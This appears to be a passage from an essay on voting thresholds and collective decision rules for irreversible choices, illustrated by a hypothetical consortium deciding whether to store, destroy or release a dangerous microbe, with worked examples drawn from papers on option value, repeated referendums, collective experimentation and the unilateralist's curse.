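Bangert would therefore protect some things without putting them to a vote. Planners should avoid systems that force later people to continue in the same direction, and should preserve the ability to revise decisions and compensate anyone they harmed. His example is German transport policy, which he thinks committed the country so heavily to one kind of system that it can now hardly respond to climate change, noise and the lack of space in cities. He would forbid an option only to avoid a particularly large risk, and he thinks most disputes about sustainability don't involve a risk that large.

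This is more modest than a tyranny, and it is the right requirement for an engineer designing a repository or a freezer. It helps less when people disagree about whether a decision closes off too much, because some court, committee or official would have to judge that, and would then have power over the majority on the questions that matter most. The consortium's members could limit that power by letting the committee delay a vote to burn the cultures and demand a second one after a year, but not make the decision itself.

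## Voting rules for irreversible decisions

Before a group sets a threshold, it has to decide what to put on the ballot. Suppose the consortium's 100 members rank three choices for their microbe. Forty put destruction first, 25 put storage first and 35 put use first. Everyone who puts destruction or use first puts storage second. If members vote only for their first choice, destruction wins with 40 votes. Yet 60 members would rather store the microbe than destroy it, and 65 would rather store it than use it.

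A run-off between the two leading options would not help, because storage would be eliminated in the first round. The 25 members who wanted storage would then decide which of the two irreversible acts won, and at least 60 members would have preferred storage to the winner.

Voting first on whether to end storage, and only then on what to do instead, can be worse. As many as 75 members might vote to end storage, each hoping for their own favourite, and that is enough to pass a two-thirds rule. If 15 of the 25 storage supporters prefer destruction to use, destruction would then win the second vote by 55 to 45. If the 35 members who want to use the microbe foresee this, they should vote to keep it in storage, which would then survive by 60 to 40. It is safer to have members rank all three options and then choose the one that beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison, which here is storage.

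Now suppose the 35 who want to use the microbe learn that a rival laboratory would be its custodian. Using it is still their first choice, but they would rather see it destroyed than left with the rival. Destruction then beats storage by 75 to 25, although nobody has learned anything new about the microbe. A ballot that offers storage should therefore name the custodian.

Destruction beats storage, but it beats use only if at least 11 of the storage supporters prefer destruction to use. If nine or fewer do, use beats destruction. Storage beats use, so every option then loses to another.

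### A project that members can postpone

Once the ballot offers only one irreversible option and the status quo, the group can choose what share of the vote the irreversible option needs to pass. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, worked out the best threshold for a group whose members learn their own interests over time.

In their model, a group votes on an irreversible project, such as releasing the microbe. If members reject it, they vote again in a second period, and that vote is final. In each period after the group adopts the project, the members it suits gain 1, the others gain nothing, and everyone loses c. Members know whether the project suits them now, but not whether it will suit them in the second period until that period arrives. In the main case, a fresh coin toss for each member decides whether it suits them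 then, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both votes use the same threshold.

Suppose first that there is no second vote. If the project suits a member today, that member expects 1 + 0.5 − 2c from it over the two periods and votes for it if c is below 0.75. If it does not suit them today, they expect 0.5 − 2c and vote for it only if c is below 0.25. The two kinds of member therefore disagree when c is between 0.25 and 0.75. Across projects in that range, the supporters' average gain equals the opponents' average loss, so a simple majority is the best rule.

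A second vote changes what rejection means. In a large group with a simple majority rule, a rejected project has about an even chance of passing next time. Under a two-thirds rule, it has almost none. This affects how people vote in the first period:

| Project and voter | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting, simple majority | Value of waiting, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0.2, does not suit the voter today | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0 |
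| Cost 0.8, suits the voter today | −0.10 | −0.15 | about 0 |

The higher threshold makes voters readier to adopt the cheap project early. Under a simple majority, members who would not gain from it today vote against it because they can probably have it later, when it may suit them. Under a two-thirds rule, they expect to lose it for good if they reject it, so they vote for it and it passes unanimously. The higher threshold makes voters more cautious about the expensive project. Under a simple majority, members vote for it even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because it may pass later anyway and they can at least get today's benefit.

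Messner and Polborn found that, with a second vote, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (about 63.6 per cent) and two thirds, apart from rounding. Simple majority, the best rule without a second vote, becomes the worst, and even requiring unanimity does better on average.

They also found that being able to wait can leave a group worse off. This never happens to a single person who chooses well, but members of a group cannot control how the others will vote later. In a very large group, their formulas give an average gain per member of about 0.19 from one final vote by simple majority, but only about 0.10 if a second vote is allowed under the same rule. The best supermajority rule recovers nearly all of this loss, though in groups of more than five members it never quite matches the single final vote.

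A group can avoid the loss by setting a higher threshold for the second vote than for the first. Messner and Polborn doubt that this is usually practical, because people can present an old proposal as a new one. The consortium could apply the rule more easily, since everyone would recognise a second proposal to release the same microbe. But if members were also learning about the microbe itself, the rule would make release hardest just when they had the best evidence.

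The range of 63.6 per cent to two thirds is not a general recommendation. If every project cost exactly 0.25, a simple majority would be best. The best threshold also moves closer to a simple majority as members' interests become more stable, and reaches it if those interests never change.

Messner and Polborn also considered letting the group repeal the project in some cases, with the same threshold for repeal, and the best threshold stayed between 7/11 and three quarters. In their model, a supermajority is useful largely because it selects projects whose winners gain more than the losers lose. Their result so far supports high thresholds for projects with uncertain effects, but it doesn't show that irreversible projects need higher thresholds than reversible ones.

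### Voting every year on the same irreversible step

Irreversibility matters more in the model in *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021). Britain's 2016 referendum required only a simple majority to leave the European Union. People widely expected leaving to be irreversible for a generation, whereas a vote to remain would have allowed another referendum later. *Brexit* studies repeated votes between a reversible option and an irreversible one. For the consortium, these could be storage and destruction.

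Each year, storage is worth 0.5 to every member, while destruction is worth 1 to the members it suits and 0 to the others. The share it suits changes from year to year, and each member's position changes with it. After destruction, members' payoffs keep changing, but they no longer have a choice. The discount factor δ is the weight members give to next year's results compared with this year's, so with a factor of 0.9, next year counts nine tenths as much.

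If the group could undo destruction, it should destroy the microbe whenever that suited more than half of its members. Because it cannot, it should require a share of

cutoff = ½ + option value

The option value here is what the group expects to gain from still having the choice next year. Moldovanu and Rosar's equation for it is

option value = δ × E[ max(0, cutoff − p) ]

where p is the share of members whom destruction will suit next year. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the expected value on the right is half the square of the cutoff. Solving the equation then gives

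cutoff = (1 − √(1 − δ)) ÷ δ

The right majority to require is about 59 per cent at a discount factor of 0.5, two-thirds at 0.75 and about 76 per cent at 0.9. Montenegro required 55 per cent in its 2006 independence referendum, which would be right only if voters gave the next period a third of the weight of the present one.

The best threshold also depends on how often the group votes. If support at each vote is independent of support at earlier votes, and the discount rate is 3 per cent a year, the formula gives a threshold of about 85 per cent for yearly votes and 66 per cent for a vote every ten years. A group that votes often can wait for a year in which destruction suits nearly everyone, so it gives up more by acting on a narrow majority.

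The voting threshold has to account for the option value because voters will not. A member who benefits from destroying the microbe now gains 0.5 this year, while the option value is only 0.26 at a discount factor of 0.9. That member therefore votes to destroy it even when the group as a whole would do better to wait.

If destruction suits fewer than half of the members in an average year, and the members care enough about the future, it is best never to destroy the microbe. For example, if destruction suits 40 per cent on average, keeping the microbe is best at any discount factor above about 0.83. The members may still vote for destruction because each expects the others to do so soon.

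Moldovanu and Rosar illustrate this with a case in which the irreversible option suits about 43 per cent of voters on average and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose destruction suits a member today, and the member expects the microbe to stay in storage for ever. By their formula, storage is worth 0.64 more than destruction in later years. This outweighs the 0.5 that the member would gain from destruction today, so the member votes for storage. If the member instead expects the others to burn the cultures in the first year that destruction suits a majority, voting for storage would only delay destruction a little. The advantage of storage in later years then falls to 0.31, which is less than 0.5, so the member votes for destruction.

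Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. Economists call each pattern an equilibrium, because nobody does better by changing only their own vote. In the bad equilibrium, even the members who vote for destruction would have preferred permanent storage. In this example, a threshold above about 79 per cent removes the bad equilibrium, because members then expect storage to last long enough to be worth voting for.

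This suggests that campaigners can make an irreversible step more likely just by persuading people that it is inevitable. A member who would happily keep the microbe forever may stop supporting storage after hearing that the consortium will burn it next year anyway.

The case for a high threshold depends on voters having strong and changeable interests. A simple majority would choose correctly if everyone's interests were fixed, and it can also be the best rule when most voters care only moderately about the result. If interests tend to persist but can still change, the bad equilibrium may become the only equilibrium with a fixed cutoff, because people who benefit from destruction today expect to benefit from it tomorrow.

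### Successive votes and required margins

A high threshold is hard to set exactly because the right figure depends on how support will vary in future. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019), which used an earlier version of the model, therefore also examined a rule that requires two successive votes for the irreversible option. After the British referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60 per cent vote in the House of Commons.

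If destruction requires two successive votes, the consortium cannot destroy its microbe in the year of the first successful vote, so no member can gain from destruction that year. In the model, all members also have the same expectations about later years, so they all vote against starting the process if destruction would make those years worse. The rule therefore removes the bad equilibrium whatever majority each vote requires. However, it delays destruction when destruction is the right choice. Requiring a supermajority in each vote adds to the delay, so two simple majorities often do better.

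The consortium could also require a two-thirds majority for either final outcome, which would be to destroy the microbe or to store it permanently and never vote again. If neither side reached two thirds, the consortium would vote again the next year. Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave the European Union, described a similar threshold shortly before the referendum. He said that a 52 to 48 result for remaining would be unfinished business, but that two thirds to one third would end the matter.

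The margin works because it lets members end the repeated votes. Those who fear a bad decision later can make storage permanent in a year when destruction suits few people. This makes storage more valuable in every other year, even to members whom destruction suits that year. In the example with a 43 per cent average, the margin is certain to remove the bad equilibrium only if the discount factor is above about 0.92. Two successive votes would remove it at any factor above 0.875, so they are more reliable at 0.9.

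The rules also differ in how long they protect the microbe if members do not think ahead. Suppose that support for destruction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent each year, and that everyone votes according to that year's interests:

| What destruction requires | Chance that the microbe survives ten yearly votes |
|---|---|
| A simple majority | 0.1% |
| Two thirds | 1.7% |
| Simple majorities in two successive years | 14% |
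| Two thirds, with storage permanent if two thirds vote for it | 50% |

A two-thirds rule is therefore weak protection if opinion swings this much. It gives the microbe an expected life of three votes, compared with two under a simple majority and one under a rule that always passes. The required margin protects the microbe far better because a vote for permanent storage ends the opportunities to destroy it.

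The consortium may not be able to keep a promise to store a dangerous microbe permanently, though. Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge that their rule works only if a group can commit to the reversible option. The consortium's successors could still incinerate the cultures, and they should be able to if the freezer starts to fail. Two successive votes, with an exception for emergencies, seem better for the consortium.

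For ballots with more than two options, Moldovanu and Rosar suggest requiring larger majorities for more extreme choices, or making the decisions one at a time. Deciding one at a time needs care, because the 75 members might vote to end storage before agreeing on what should replace it.

### Trials that a group can stop

Members behave differently when they can reverse a decision and can learn about it only by trying it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) models a group that keeps voting on whether to continue an experiment. The consortium could vote this way on a test of its microbe in a sealed waste tank, provided it could shut the tank down safely.

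In the basic model, the experiment benefits some members of the group and not others, and at first nobody knows which. Members who benefit receive occasional gains, and after the first one they know they are winners. A member who has gained nothing becomes steadily more doubtful of being a winner. The group can return to a safe alternative at any time.

Suppose the tank is worth an average of 2 a year to some members, the winners, with gains arriving about once every five years, and nothing to the others. Closing it is worth 1 a year to everyone. Each member starts with a 60 per cent chance of being a winner. After about two years, 20 per cent of members have received a gain, and each of the other 80 per cent now has only an even chance of being a winner. Strulovici finds that members of a very large group vote as if they had nothing to gain from learning more, so these 80 per cent close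 the tank. Keeping it open would have benefited 60 per cent of members and been worth an average of 1.2 a year per member, compared with 1 from closing it. One person deciding alone, with the same odds and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, would have kept it open for about ten years without a gain before closing it.

Group members have two reasons to be less patient. A member may turn out to be a loser after the winners have enough votes to continue the experiment forever, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. A member may also turn out to be a winner but see the others end the experiment, which he calls winner frustration. Requiring unanimity to continue removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse. In the basic model, no fixed threshold gives the best result, but the group can achieve it by agreeing at the start that the number of votes needed to continue will rise over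 time. If the experiment is worthwhile, the number of members who know they are winners should rise too.

Simple majorities take an irreversible step too quickly in Moldovanu and Rosar's model, and they stop a reversible experiment too quickly in Strulovici's. A group that requires a two-thirds vote to destroy or release a microbe has no reason to require one for a contained test as well, since that could prevent it from learning what it needs for the larger decision.

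Strulovici's result about stopping too early depends on how news arrives. He finds that when experiments produce sudden bad news instead of sudden good news, groups may continue for too long or stop too soon, depending on where they start. Trials of a dangerous technology may well fit this case, since the clearest news could be an accident.

The voting rule that is best in theory may also not work best in practice. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simple model of this kind in the laboratory. The best rule in their model prevented members from voting at intermediate stages, which kept them from abandoning a policy too soon. But the laboratory groups did better under simple majority. This is a reason to try out a complicated voting schedule on a small matter before writing it into a charter.

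### When one member can act for everyone

Voters in these models disagree mainly because their interests differ. People who want the same thing can also disagree about whether an act would achieve it, and sometimes any one of them can act without a vote. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that acts that one person can take alone will happen more often than they should, even if everyone cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

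Suppose five laboratories hold the microbe and releasing it would be a mistake. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the microbe is 41 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. The risk rises even though each laboratory is as careful as before, because any one of them can release the microbe on its own.

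The same example shows how much a group can gain by combining its judgements. As before, suppose the microbe has a 30 per cent chance of being beneficial, that a beneficial release is worth 100 and a harmful one −200, and that each laboratory has its own test that is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Who decides | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One laboratory with one test | 13 |
| Five laboratories, any of which may release the microbe | −27 |
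| Five laboratories, by majority vote | 28.5 |

Five laboratories acting separately do worse than a single laboratory, even though five tests contain far more information than one. If the laboratories vote, they come close to the value of 30 that a perfect test would give. A simple majority is also the best threshold here, since two favourable results out of five would not be enough to justify a release. Three make the microbe 79 per cent likely to be beneficial, which is above the required two thirds.

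A laboratory could avoid much of the problem by considering why nobody else has acted. Its own favourable result raises the chance of benefit to 79 per cent. But if the other four laboratories have completed their tests and decided against release, their results must have been unfavourable. Given all five results, the chance of benefit is less than 0.1 per cent. Their inaction is weaker evidence if the laboratory does not know whether they have run their tests yet, so it should ask them before releasing anything.

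Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* describes two ways to follow it, deliberating with the others or deferring to them, and also recommends that members agree on a code of conduct. For the laboratories, this could mean sharing all their results before anyone acts and then accepting a majority vote.

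The unilateralist's curse is most serious when the act is irreversible. Someone who spoils a surprise party by telling the guest has decided for everybody, and nobody can make the guest forget. By contrast, if a laboratory wrongly starts a contained trial, others can still persuade it to stop. Schubert and Garfinkel also conjecture that people who refuse to defer may be especially likely to take irreversible decisions rashly, because overconfidence could cause both.

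Conformity can also do harm, because one laboratory may be right when the other four are wrong. Its staff may be the only ones who have noticed that a freezer is failing, for example. A sensible code would let any laboratory take a protective step on its own if others can reverse it, such as moving the cultures to a safer building or suspending a trial. It would require agreement before anyone released the microbe or destroyed the last culture.

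### Releasing a copy and destroying the last one

Whether one holder can destroy a technology for everyone depends on how the group stores it. If each of the five laboratories has its own cultures, one mistaken release is enough to put the microbe in the sea, but the microbe disappears only if all five destroy theirs. If they share one freezer that any keyholder can open, each of them can do either. Suppose each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring release, and the same chance of wrongly favouring destruction:

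| Arrangement | Chance of a mistaken release | Chance of mistakenly destroying every culture |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories with their own cultures | 41% | 0.001% |
| One freezer, any of five keyholders can open it | 41% | 41% |
| One freezer, three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One freezer, all five must agree | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Separate cultures therefore protect well against mistaken destruction but poorly against mistaken release. The same is true when several parties hold the weights of an AI model.

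Requiring all five keyholders to agree makes a mistaken act very unlikely, but it gives each of them a veto. If releasing the microbe would be right and each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Destruction has the same problem when the laboratories hold separate cultures, because any laboratory that refuses to burn its own keeps the microbe in existence. Either of the two smallpox custodians could preserve the virus in this way.

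*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that a veto can produce the unilateralist's curse without making anything irreversible. If one member turns down an offer that will still be open next year, the group can accept it then. A veto on destruction is also easy to reverse while the freezer holds, but reversing it after an escape would not undo the harm. Requiring three of the five to agree avoids most mistakes of both kinds, provided the keyholders judge independently.

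### Shared errors, powerful custodians and escapes

It is a strong assumption that the laboratories make errors independently. If all five rely on the same test, they will all be wrong 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote then has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful release, instead of 0.9 per cent, and is no more reliable than one laboratory's decision. If each laboratory can act alone, the chance that at least one releases a harmful microbe falls from 41 to 10 per cent. A group that has only one source of evidence should add a second kind of test before it adds more voters or raises its threshold.

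The voting models also assume that the result takes effect. Under a threshold of 79 per cent, a custodian could still burn the microbe without a vote, or refuse to give up the cultures after 79 per cent had voted to destroy them. The custodian's consent can therefore matter more than the number of votes, and the others might offer compensation to get it. Messner and Polborn note that if members could pay one another and everyone could see who gained and lost, any threshold would lead members to adopt a project exactly when its benefits exceeded its costs. They consider such payments unrealistic in most political decisions, and a government that keeps a stock for its own security may not accept any payment for it.

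The thresholds also change a good deal if the stored technology can escape. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, the reversible option is safe, so waiting costs only what members would have gained from acting sooner. Let e be the yearly chance of an escape, and L the loss it causes each member compared with having destroyed the microbe. If support for destruction is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the best cutoff becomes the solution of

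cutoff = ½ + δ × [ (1 − e) × cutoff² ÷ 2 − e × L ]

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no escape risk, this gives the same 76 per cent as before. With a 1 per cent yearly risk, the cutoff falls to 63 per cent if each member would lose 5 from an escape, 54 per cent if each would lose 10, and 39 per cent if each would lose 20. For comparison, a member can gain at most 0.5 from destruction in any one year. With the cutoff at 39 per cent, the group should destroy the microbe even when most members would prefer to keep it that year.

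In both voting models, a threshold that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high. This may not hold when storage is dangerous, because a minority that blocks destruction prolongs the risk for everyone. The consortium could link its threshold to inspections, for example by requiring three quarters of the votes for destruction while inspectors judge the freezer safe, and a simple majority once they do not.
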